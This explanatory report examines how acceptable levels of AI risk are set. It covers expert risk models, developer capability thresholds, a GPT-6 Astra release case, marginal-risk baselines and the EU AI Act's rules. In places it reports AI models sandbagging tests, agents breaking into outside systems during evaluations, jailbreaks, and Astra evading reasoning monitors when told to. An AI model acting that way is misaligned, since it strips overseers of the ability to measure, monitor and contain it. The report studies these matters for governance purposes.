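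Analysts could vary one factor at a time in a working network to see which affects the risk most. They could also assume that the risk has become intolerable and work backwards to the most likely causes. Jackson and colleagues illustrate their approach with AI-assisted phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) but do not propose a definitive threshold.

They also acknowledge that nobody has data showing where intolerable risk begins, so they suggest indirect checks, such as whether a network would have predicted real attacks from the information available beforehand. One possible test case is a 2025 espionage campaign in which, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI for 80% to 90% of its tactical operations. A network that gave this campaign a 50% chance would look better than one that gave it 5%, but unlikely events sometimes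 happen, so analysts would need many such predictions to tell which network's probabilities were better.

### Dependent events and missing scenarios

As in aviation, multiplying probabilities gives the wrong answer when several steps share a cause. Suppose an attack has five steps. Half of the attackers are skilled and complete each step 80% of the time, while the other half complete each step 20% of the time. The average success rate per step is 50%, and multiplying that rate across all five steps gives 3%. The true rate is 16%, because almost all the successful attacks come from skilled attackers.

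Murray and colleagues reduce this error by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. Experts then have to remember that attackers who reach the fifth step are mostly skilled. The method still leaves out other connections. For example, it treats the number of attackers and the success rate as unrelated, although more criminals would probably attempt an attack that succeeded more often. In the invoice fraud, if the three uncertain figures always rose and fell together, the 90% range would widen from $8–48 million to $4–87 million.

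If testers fail to bring out an AI system's full ability, or the system deliberately underperforms, every estimate that the nine risk models base on its score will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would matter more than any other uncertainty if analysts added it to the calculation.

Choosing scenarios partly by their history also favours familiar attacks. As an example of a new kind of attack, Murray and colleagues describe an AI agent that uses self-spreading AI programs to attack autonomous vehicles. They think new kinds of attack probably make up only a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. This assumption is reasonable for everyday cybercrime but weaker for catastrophes, where the worst case may have no precedent. The nine scenarios also do not cover all cyber risk, so a regulator could not compare their sum with a limit on the total.

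The results also do not measure residual risk, because the researchers assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and did not model improvements in defence. In the invoice-fraud example, AI increases the yearly loss by about $13.4 million, to $19.4 million. If safeguards prevented three-quarters of this increase, the loss would be about $9.4 million. A developer would need evidence that its safeguards achieve that reduction before comparing the lower figure with a limit.

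### Sparse data, anchored experts and false precision

Reliable figures on cybercrime are hard to find because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims may hide attacks to protect their reputations. Jackson and colleagues add that security companies may overstate threats to increase demand for their products. The link between test scores and harm can also be weak. Murray and colleagues used Cybench scores to estimate the chance that a victim pays a ransom, partly because the benchmark's cryptography tasks give some indication of how well attackers can lock data. Several of the human experts doubted that skill at such tasks would carry over to ransom negotiations.

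Data on biological attacks are scarcer still. Murray and colleagues describe work by Luca Righetti that starts from a hypothetical result in which AI increases by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. Righetti then estimates how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become. To do this, he has to judge how many people with the ability would ever try, with little historical evidence to go on. If, for example, there had been no such epidemic in 30 years, the 3/*n* rule from the previous section would show only that the yearly chance of one was probably below 10%.

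When data are lacking, experts may stay too close to the first number they see, which is called anchoring. Murray and colleagues recognise this risk in showing reviewers a finished baseline. Several experts could instead build their own risk models before comparing them, but this would take more resources. One member of the ransomware panel had the opposite problem, giving a value for a factor with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it.

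Experts may also underestimate the effect of rare, very costly attacks. If 99 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $1 billion, the average is about $11 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack will think of $1 million. Murray and colleagues recommend estimating such extremes separately.

These weaknesses make it easy to read too much into a precise-looking total. If a model multiplies eight probabilities and each is a tenth higher than it should be, the result will be more than twice what it should be. Giving a range helps, but the experts' ranges don't account for the possibility that the analysts chose the wrong steps or omitted an important scenario. A stated 90% range may therefore contain the true loss much less than 90% of the time.

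Murray and colleagues describe a more cautious alternative, by Wisakanto and colleagues, that sorts likelihood and severity into broad bands spanning orders of magnitude. This makes the uncertainty harder to overlook, but a developer could halve a risk without changing its band.

### Estimates that others can correct

Murray and colleagues defend explicit numbers because vague words are harder to prove wrong. If a developer says its AI gives attackers "significant" help, critics would struggle to show that it doesn't. If the developer estimates that AI will multiply losses tenfold and losses stay level, it has a reason to re-examine its assumptions. Critics can also replace a single figure without disputing the rest. Someone who thinks 20 gangs attack small firms, rather than 10, can double the ransomware baseline to about $200 million.

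This seems a good reason to publish the estimates with their assumptions, but correcting them also requires evidence about what happened. Murray and colleagues expect each ransomware gang to make many more attacks once AI can solve the BountyBench tasks, and think companies monitoring cybercrime should be able to see the increase. They also plan to publish predictions before experiments that compare how well people do cyber tasks with and without AI.

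The results may still be hard to interpret, because AI abilities and criminal methods are changing at the same time. If ransomware losses stayed level, the estimate could have been too high, or firms could have improved their defences. Analysts would at least get new figures every year for frequent crimes, but they might have no clear evidence that they had greatly underestimated the risk of an engineered pandemic until one happened.

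## What developers use instead: capability thresholds and marginal risk

AI developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone can confidently estimate how much harm it will do. They therefore test what the model can do and require stronger safeguards for more capable models. They also tend to compare a model's risk with that of other models instead of with a fixed limit.

### How a capability threshold works

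Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy's principle as "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model had enough biological knowledge to help people make dangerous weapons, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

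A capability threshold lets a developer skip many of the estimates that a full risk model needs. If an AI model can't help anyone make a virus, the developer doesn't need to know how many people would try. Once it can, the developer has to decide how strong the safeguards must be, and that depends on how much risk is acceptable.

The table summarises the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and gives examples from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach. A misaligned AI system is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

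| Threshold | Ability that triggers it | What the developer should then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly helps people with basic technical training | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic: new kinds of such weapon | Replaces scarce specialists for a well-funded team | Make the same argument about well-funded attackers |
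| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Has enough access and independence to make serious sabotage plausible | Make a strong argument that the AI won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely |
| Anthropic: automated research | Replaces all the company's researchers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Extend the arguments to state-backed users, company insiders and the AI itself |
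| OpenAI: High | For example, helps novices create known biological threats | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release |
| OpenAI: Critical | For example, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Do the same during development, and halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

Neither company states a permitted likelihood of harm. OpenAI does define severe harm, as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, but a risk threshold also needs a likelihood. In place of one, OpenAI uses the phrase "sufficiently minimize", which AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises as so vague that it would fit any level of dangerous ability.

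Both companies quantify capability. Anthropic counts its researchers as replaceable by AI only if the AI would cost no more than about five times as much as they do. It also defines doubling the pace of progress as making two normal years' progress in one. If AI systems normally improve ninefold in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and better algorithms, doubling the pace would mean improving 81-fold (nine times nine) in a year.

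Anthropic's phrase "significantly more likely" leaves much more room for interpretation. Suppose small groups have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe without AI. A company that considers any increase of more than 10% significant would permit an extra annual risk of 1 in 10,000, while one that accepts anything short of a doubling would permit almost ten times as much. Both could sincerely claim to meet the standard.

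### Thresholds that are hard to read

Capability thresholds also work only if developers can tell when a model has crossed one. Anthropic expected its thresholds to help persuade other companies and governments to act, but found them far more ambiguous than it had anticipated. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that their risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are usually available by the time such a study ends.

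The company added the safeguards anyway. This protects the public better than waiting for proof, but the decision then depends on how much doubt the company will tolerate, which is again a judgement about acceptable risk. Something similar happened with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

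Anthropic then revised the research threshold in April and again in July. The July change dealt with cases where AI tools speed up research but overall progress doesn't accelerate. If AI doubled the pace while other factors halved it, the pace would stay the same and the model would not cross the threshold. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace gives less reason to expect that. This is sensible, but the revision also shows that a threshold's wording can matter a lot once the company has started to approach it.

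### GPT-6 Astra: a release at the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it found a way to break out of a well-protected web browser and run commands on the computer.

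One successful attack is strong evidence of ability because it proves that an attack is possible. Showing that the safeguards work is harder because they have to stop nearly every attempt.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but initially limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more people working on defence. It judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and supported this judgement with comparisons like those below.

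| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests that used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% of tests | No tests |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | Baseline | Roughly half as many |

The first row shows that the share of jailbreaks that got past the model fell from 41% to 8.5%, about a fifth of the earlier figure. The model is only one layer of protection, so filters and monitoring should stop some of the rest. But Astra is better at attacking computers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the safeguards let through a fifth as many harmful requests, but each successful request is ten times as likely to lead to a severe attack. The risk would double despite the better safeguards.

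The second row comes from a test modelled on an earlier incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into an outside company's systems during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI ran the test without the normal cyber safeguards, so the result reflects the model itself. The announcement does not give the number of tests. If there were 100 independent tests, a true rate of up to 3% would still be consistent with seeing no attempts. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

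The system card includes a stricter jailbreak test, in which an automated attacker gets many attempts and the model succeeds only if it resists all of them. This simulates a determined attacker better than a single attempt does. Other tests use difficult examples from real conversations, and OpenAI warns that their error rates don't represent ordinary use, so outsiders can't use them to estimate yearly harm.

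One safeguard became less dependable with Astra. OpenAI monitors the model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this finding, but it doesn't explain how much risk the weaker safeguard adds or how much more risk would have stopped the release.

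Outsiders do not know how much residual risk OpenAI judged acceptable for Astra. They can tell that Astra has dangerous abilities, that OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and that Astra did better than its predecessor in several tests. But OpenAI's statement that the risk is sufficiently low is consistent with both a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 50 yearly chance of a severe attack using Astra.

The threshold still affected what OpenAI did. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. After the earlier incident, it had also paused some frontier training for two weeks, and it held back its largest training run until 28 August. A vague criterion can therefore lead to precautions that delay training and release. But outsiders can't tell whether the precautions were sufficient, or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard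 to its next model.

### Risk reports and ratings in words

Anthropic's current policy requires more than a statement of whether a model has crossed a threshold. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report that assesses the absolute risk left after safeguards for each threat, gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic has said the reports "quantify risk", but the policy doesn't require a numerical estimate or set a maximum level of risk.

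Without numbers, a company has to describe risk in words, which are hard to compare. If a developer rates the risk of misalignment "very low" in July and "low" in September, the risk may have risen. But the first rating might cover sabotage by one model inside the company, while the second covers every model that customers use. The developer may also have become less confident in its tests without finding any new danger. A reader has to check that both ratings cover the same systems, harms and period before treating the difference as a change in risk.

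Even ratings of the same thing can mislead. If "very low" means a yearly chance below 1 in 10,000 and "low" means anything from there to 1 in 100, a rise from 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 9,000 changes the rating, but a rise from 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 110, which multiplies the risk by more than 80, does not. If the developer hasn't defined the terms, outsiders can't tell which of these rises would change the rating.

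Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires outside review only if a report covering a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold omits information a reader would need to judge the overall risk, or if the trust that helps oversee the company requests it. Reviewers could catch weak reasoning, but they too would need a stated level of acceptable risk to tell whether the company had exceeded it.

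### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds over a chosen baseline. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds little risk if the same instructions are easy to find online. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis more narrowly, as arguing that its own systems pose relatively less risk given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

Developers use several baselines, sometimes for measuring ability and sometimes for judging risk.

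| Baseline | Where developers use it |
|---|---|
| Earlier technology | OpenAI's High threshold for biological threats asks what the model adds to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons refers to a world with only the best AI of 2023. |
| The company's previous model | OpenAI compares Astra's safety results with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. |
| Rivals' models | Anthropic may consider the risks from other companies' systems when justifying its decisions. |

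A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, shows how much risk has built up since then, but it becomes less useful for predicting the effect of one more release because an attacker in 2026 isn't limited to the tools of 2021. A baseline that moves with each release can make every increase look small, even when the total is large.

In a hypothetical example, AI systems create a 1% yearly chance of a severe attack. A company lets each new model raise that risk by at most 10% over the previous model, and each model raises it by the full 10%.

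| Release | Yearly chance of a severe attack | Increase over the last model | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00% | – | – |
| First | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| Fourth | 1.46% | 10% | 46% |
| Eighth | 2.14% | 10% | 114% |

Although every model meets the company's rule, the total risk more than doubles in eight releases, because 1.1 to the eighth power is 2.14. After 24 releases, it would be nearly ten times the original. A fixed limit of 1.5% would have stopped the fifth release, at 1.61%.

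Comparing a model with a rival's doesn't solve this problem. If two companies take turns releasing models and each allows itself 10% more risk than the other's latest model, the allowed risk still doubles within eight releases, even though each company has made only four. The railway principle GAMAB prevents this build-up because it allows no increase in total risk.

#### When the comparison is reasonable

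The best argument for marginal comparison is that a release decision changes only part of the total risk. Suppose 100 criminal groups would use a company's new model, but 90 of them would switch to an equally capable rival model if the company withheld it. The release gives ten groups help they would not otherwise have. Attributing all 100 groups' use to the release would exaggerate the benefit of withholding the model, and might lead the company to deprive defenders of a useful tool for little gain in safety.

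Anthropic also argues that if the more careful developers paused, the world might be less safe than if nobody had. Developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on advanced models.

#### When every company can use the same excuse

Now suppose that two companies offer equally capable models. If either company withdrew its model, all 100 criminal groups would use the other. Each model's marginal risk is therefore zero, so each company can justify keeping its model available. Yet if both companies withdrew their models, none of the groups would have this help. Adding up the marginal risks gives zero and misses the harm that the two companies make possible together.

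The argument also depends on facts that a developer may not know. A rival's model might have stronger safeguards than it appears to, or the rival might be willing to withdraw it. Calling the other risks "unavoidable" assumes that neither companies nor governments could stop them.

Anthropic's policy includes some protection against misuse of the marginal-risk argument. If the company considers the industry's absolute risk high but goes ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, it has to report how rivals' abilities and safeguards compare with its own, how this affected its decision and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the oversight trust have to explicitly approve the report. The company also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the industry's total. These rules make the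 company's reasoning easier to criticise, but they don't limit the industry's total risk.

### Why a safety case needs a limit from outside

British nuclear operators already use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer might write one for cyberattack risk. The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template divides this into narrower claims until test results can support or refute each one.

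For example, an AI system might enable someone without technical expertise to find flaws in critical national infrastructure as skillfully as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer chooses tasks that require the same skills, shows that they are good substitutes for real attacks, and tests whether the system gives people that much help. It starts with the easiest dangerous tasks, reasoning that a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The developer also has to record the case's assumptions and the ways it could fail. The case relies partly on monitoring after release, because nobody can list every new kind of attack in advance.

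This structure exposes weak links that a list of test scores would hide, but it doesn't define "unacceptable". Goemans and colleagues assume that somebody outside the safety case has already decided how much risk is acceptable, taking the benefits into account. They use a verbal threshold because they think numerical thresholds can't yet be evaluated reliably for frontier AI. They acknowledge that this leaves significant room for interpretation.

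Even perfect evidence would not determine how much risk is acceptable. The hypothetical dosing assistant met one limit and exceeded another with the same residual risk, and its safety case would have the same structure under both.

The template also uses the simplest kind of argument, that the system lacks the dangerous ability. OpenAI could not make this argument about Astra's cyber risk. When a model has the dangerous ability, its developer has to argue that the safeguards will hold or that the model will behave well despite its abilities. Since no safeguard works every time, the developer then needs to decide how often a failure is acceptable. The missing limit therefore matters more as models become more capable.

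Goemans and colleagues point out that combining safety cases into one for the whole model would require showing that several individually acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable one. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe in each of five independent ways, its total yearly chance would be about 1 in 200, and someone would still have to decide whether that was acceptable.

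### Competition and Anthropic's commitment to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* said that if the company couldn't install the required safeguards immediately, it would reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" in the meantime. Anthropic didn't define those levels numerically, but its commitment didn't depend on what rivals were doing.

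The February rewrite separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic now aims to promote the recommendations, which include the strong arguments in the table of thresholds, but it does not commit to following all of them on its own. Its commitments to delay apply only in certain competitive situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
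| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed the rivals' overall reduction of risk, delaying as needed |
| It has strong evidence that a rival uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Suppose one rival is close behind and has weak safeguards. Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every rival can make a strong safety argument. Yet this may be one of the most dangerous situations, because two companies are racing and at least one is careless. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the table doesn't cover. But it hasn't committed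 to pausing in those cases, so outsiders can't hold it to doing so.

In 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to the press report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). The company said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. This is better than weakening the requirements quietly, but one careless company could still lower the standard for others.

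Anthropic gives three reasons for its change. The ambiguous test results make it hard to convince others that the danger is real, the political climate has turned against regulation, and one company may be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. On the last point, it cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

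These reasons are plausible, and a promise that no company could keep would not protect anyone. But Anthropic earns money from the models it would have to delay, so it has an interest in believing that a pause would do no good. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the competitive situations applies. If it overestimates how close its rivals are, it will delay less often than its policy intends.

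The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has similarly mixed views in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow, and it welcomes the new reports, though they still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose. It worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

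A shared limit would remove part of this incentive, because a company that delayed a model to meet the limit would know that its rivals had to meet it too. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

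## Laws and standards that require acceptable risk without giving a level

A law could set the external limit that developers' own policies lack. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, because it makes acceptable residual risk a condition for selling certain AI systems. But legislators didn't specify how much risk is acceptable, and the standards bodies now working out the details leave that decision to the companies. American lawmakers haven't set a level either.

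### Who judges the risk under Article 9

The duty applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices, and systems for marking exams, sorting job applications or scoring people's credit. Under the Act, the company that puts such a system on the market is its provider.

*Article 9* (the European Commission's online edition, as amended to July 2026) requires providers to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges this. In practice the provider judges first, because it runs the risk management process. A regulator may disagree later, but the article sets no level for it to enforce.

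The article gives providers some direction on how to reach an acceptable level of risk. They must eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design, add controls where appropriate for risks they can't eliminate, and give the organisations that use the system the information they need. They must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. This testing requirement is the closest the article comes to a numerical limit, but the article sets no values for the thresholds.

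Fixing the threshold in advance prevents a provider from loosening it after a bad test result. Suppose a provider sets a threshold of 0.5% for an exam-marking tool, which then wrongly fails 0.8% of the scripts in a test (the figures are invented). The provider must improve the tool and can't raise the threshold to 1%. But it could have chosen 1% at the start, as long as it could argue that this suited the tool's purpose.

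Paragraph 3 limits the article to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Read literally, this excludes hazards that nobody knows how to reduce, although such hazards may be the best reason to keep a system off the market. The gap is probably small, since a provider can usually at least warn people.

The duty does not apply yet. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, the 2026 amendments postponed the rules by 16 months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that when the Commission proposed a delay, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen explained that standards and guidelines should be ready before the rules apply. The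 delay will therefore lead to a defined level of acceptable risk only if those documents include one.

### The dispute over "as far as possible"

The Commission's 2021 draft was worded more strictly, requiring providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, argued that this was unworkable. An engineer can always add one more safeguard, and the draft didn't allow cost as a reason to stop.

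They based this argument on the history of medical devices, where European rules use the same phrase. Those rules define it as reducing risk as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, but the Commission left that definition out of its AI draft. In 2010 the Commission had objected when the medical-device standard, ISO 14971, equated the phrase with ALARP, the British rule that lets a company refuse a safeguard whose cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. ISO then clarified that in Europe manufacturers had to reduce risks regardless of economic considerations.

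Manufacturers still considered costs after the change. The organisations that certify medical devices said they were unsure when manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to put economic analysis in a separate document, so a rule that was meant to be strict encouraged companies to hide how they had decided.

In practice, certifiers came to accept "state of the art" risk management as evidence that a manufacturer had done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought the same would happen with AI, and that "state of the art" would come to mean good industry practice. Big technology companies would then largely determine how much risk is acceptable. The two authors point out that Google announced in 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept to keep up with OpenAI.

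They preferred the criterion of reasonableness, which courts use in negligence cases. A court considers how likely and how severe the harm was, what a precaution would have cost and how much less useful it would have made the activity. A speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths but make cars nearly useless. Similarly, a surgical device that cuts with electricity is safer at low power, but it stops working below a certain level.

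A standard of reasonableness can also be stricter than a requirement to reduce risk "as far as possible". A provider might reduce a system's risk as far as anyone knows how, and the system might still carry more risk than its benefits justify. A reasonable judge would then keep it off the market.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino take seriously the objection that companies would settle doubtful cases in their own favour. They also accept that "as far as possible" has symbolic force against careless developers. To address the objection, they would require safety to be given more weight than cost, and would give regulators and affected people a part in the judgement. They suggest ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a compromise because risk managers already know it and it favours precaution.

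### What the final text changed

The European Parliament had proposed several amendments along these lines. Only some of them survived.

| Question | Commission's draft (2021) | Parliament's amendments (2023) | Final Article 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far must design reduce risk? | "As far as possible" | "As far as technically feasible" | "As far as technically feasible" |
| How should someone judge the remaining risk? | "Judged acceptable" | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "Judged to be acceptable" |
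| Who takes part in reducing the risk? | Not stated | Experts and outside stakeholders, when relevant | Not stated |
| Should providers weigh safeguards against the system's benefits? | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |

Legislators also accepted the Council's proposal to cover only risks that providers can reasonably reduce, and asked for "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the requirements. These phrases give providers some room to argue that a safeguard is excessive. But the word "reasonably" no longer applies to the judgement of whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and "technically feasible" does not obviously mean "affordable".

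The final article also drops a sentence that would have required providers to tell users about the residual risks. Another article requires the instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks. A school can therefore learn when an exam-marking tool is likely to go wrong without learning how much error its provider considered acceptable.

### Reading the duty through ALARP

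Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) proposes that regulators interpret the final text through reasonableness and ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) after all. On this reading, a provider can stop reducing risk where ALARP allows, but must be able to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The required level also becomes stricter over time. For example, some of a bias that nobody can yet remove from a system may be tolerable, but only until a practical remedy exists.

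An invented example shows where this differs from a literal reading. A tool that sorts university applications wrongly rejects 200 qualified students a year. Its provider could make one or both of two design changes, and the regulator values each wrongful rejection prevented at €10,000.

| Design change | Yearly cost | Wrongful rejections prevented | Value of the benefit | Required if technically feasible? | Required under ALARP? |
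|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better training data | €200,000 | 100 | €1 million | Yes | Yes |
| A much larger model | €5 million | 1 | €10,000 | Yes | No |

The ALARP reading is more workable, because a literal reading would make the provider spend €5 million to help one student. It also fits the Act's general aim of keeping burdens in proportion to risk. But Parliament proposed the word "reasonably" and the legislators left it out, so a court might hesitate to adopt this reading.

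ALARP would also give providers a point at which they could stop reducing risk, but not a maximum level of risk. In Britain it applies only below a separate limit, above which a risk is unacceptable. Teichmann compares the British unacceptable band to the AI practices that the Act prohibits, such as social scoring by governments. But the British bands are levels of risk, while the Act's categories are mostly kinds of use. The university tool is a permitted use whether it wrongly rejects 100 students or 10,000. A regulator could still judge 10,000 unacceptable, but would have to justify that judgement without a numerical limit in the law.

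### A European standard without a level

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing a risk management standard to support the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft they circulated in May, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, both for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, and makes them responsible for judging their systems against those criteria. Its scope statement excludes acceptable levels of risk.

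The draft also supports Fraser and Bello y Villarino's prediction about "state of the art". A note under its definition equates the term with what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice in technology". Providers must take the state of the art into account when they decide whether a system is fit to sell. If most exam-marking tools wrongly fail 1% of students, a provider could cite that rate as good practice, even if nobody has asked whether 1% is acceptable.

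As of December 2026, the standard is still a draft. The German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was open for public comment until 11 November. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, lists a planned publication date of 30 March 2027, which could slip. A companion standard on quality management drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough support at this stage, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the companion standard did reach a formal vote, which closed in June.

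Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that providers who follow it meet the legal requirements it covers. A provider could then gain this presumption by following a sound procedure for choosing its own level of acceptable risk. Regulators could still challenge a system that turned out to be dangerous, but they would have to overcome the presumption.

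#### Fundamental rights

For injuries, providers can borrow criteria from older industries. Methods for setting acceptable risks to rights are lacking, Prinzie writes in *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on an EU-funded forum for standards experts. She gives the example of a student whose right to education may suffer because an AI system wrongly rejects her application. The system's benefits to other people typically can't compensate for that harm. Prinzie asked readers to suggest methods, but the one reply recommended only general steps, such as combining technical and ethical assessment and consulting the people affected.

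The draft standard's annex on fundamental rights includes a section on acceptance criteria, but the annex is only guidance. Teichmann notes that the Act has no numerical thresholds for bias or loss of privacy. Existing law still sets some limits. For example, he expects that a system's remaining bias would count as unacceptable if it led to systematic discrimination.

That still leaves errors that fall on everyone alike. Every admissions system, including human admissions officers, would fail a standard that allowed no wrongful rejections, so a workable standard has to permit some rate of them. Certain students would then be told that the violation of their rights was within the permitted rate. A standards committee may understandably not want to choose that rate, but if it doesn't, each provider will choose its own.

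In *Inclusive AI governance*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) doubted that standards bodies had the expertise or legitimacy to decide questions about rights. Outsiders also have trouble following these bodies' work. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness in how they develop AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

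### The code of practice: tiers and a safety margin

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, and they can show they meet these by signing the EU's *Code of Practice* of July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires more of them than Article 9 requires of other providers. For each serious risk, signatories must define and justify acceptance criteria and explain how they will use them. They also commit to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to send their reasoning to the Commission's AI Office.

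The usual criterion is a set of risk tiers. The signatory must define these by what the model can do, though it may add risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the model's current abilities. They therefore work much like the capability thresholds developers already had.

Signatories must also leave a safety margin, which is a gap between the estimated risk and the limit to allow for error and change. A test may not bring out a model's full ability, the model may improve after the test, and people may get round its safeguards. The code requires an appropriate margin without fixing its size. Suppose two developers use the same test of virus-making skills, with these invented figures:

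| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous tier begins at a score of | 60% | 80% |
| Safety margin | 10 points | 20 points |
| Developer acts at a score of | 50% | 60% |
| A model that scores 55% | Needs stronger safeguards | Needs no further safeguards |

Developer B's rule is laxer even though its margin is twice as large, because it set its tier higher. The AI Office can ask both developers to defend their choices, which is an advantage over a purely private policy. The office could more easily find B's tier too high if the code specified how much risk a tier may represent.

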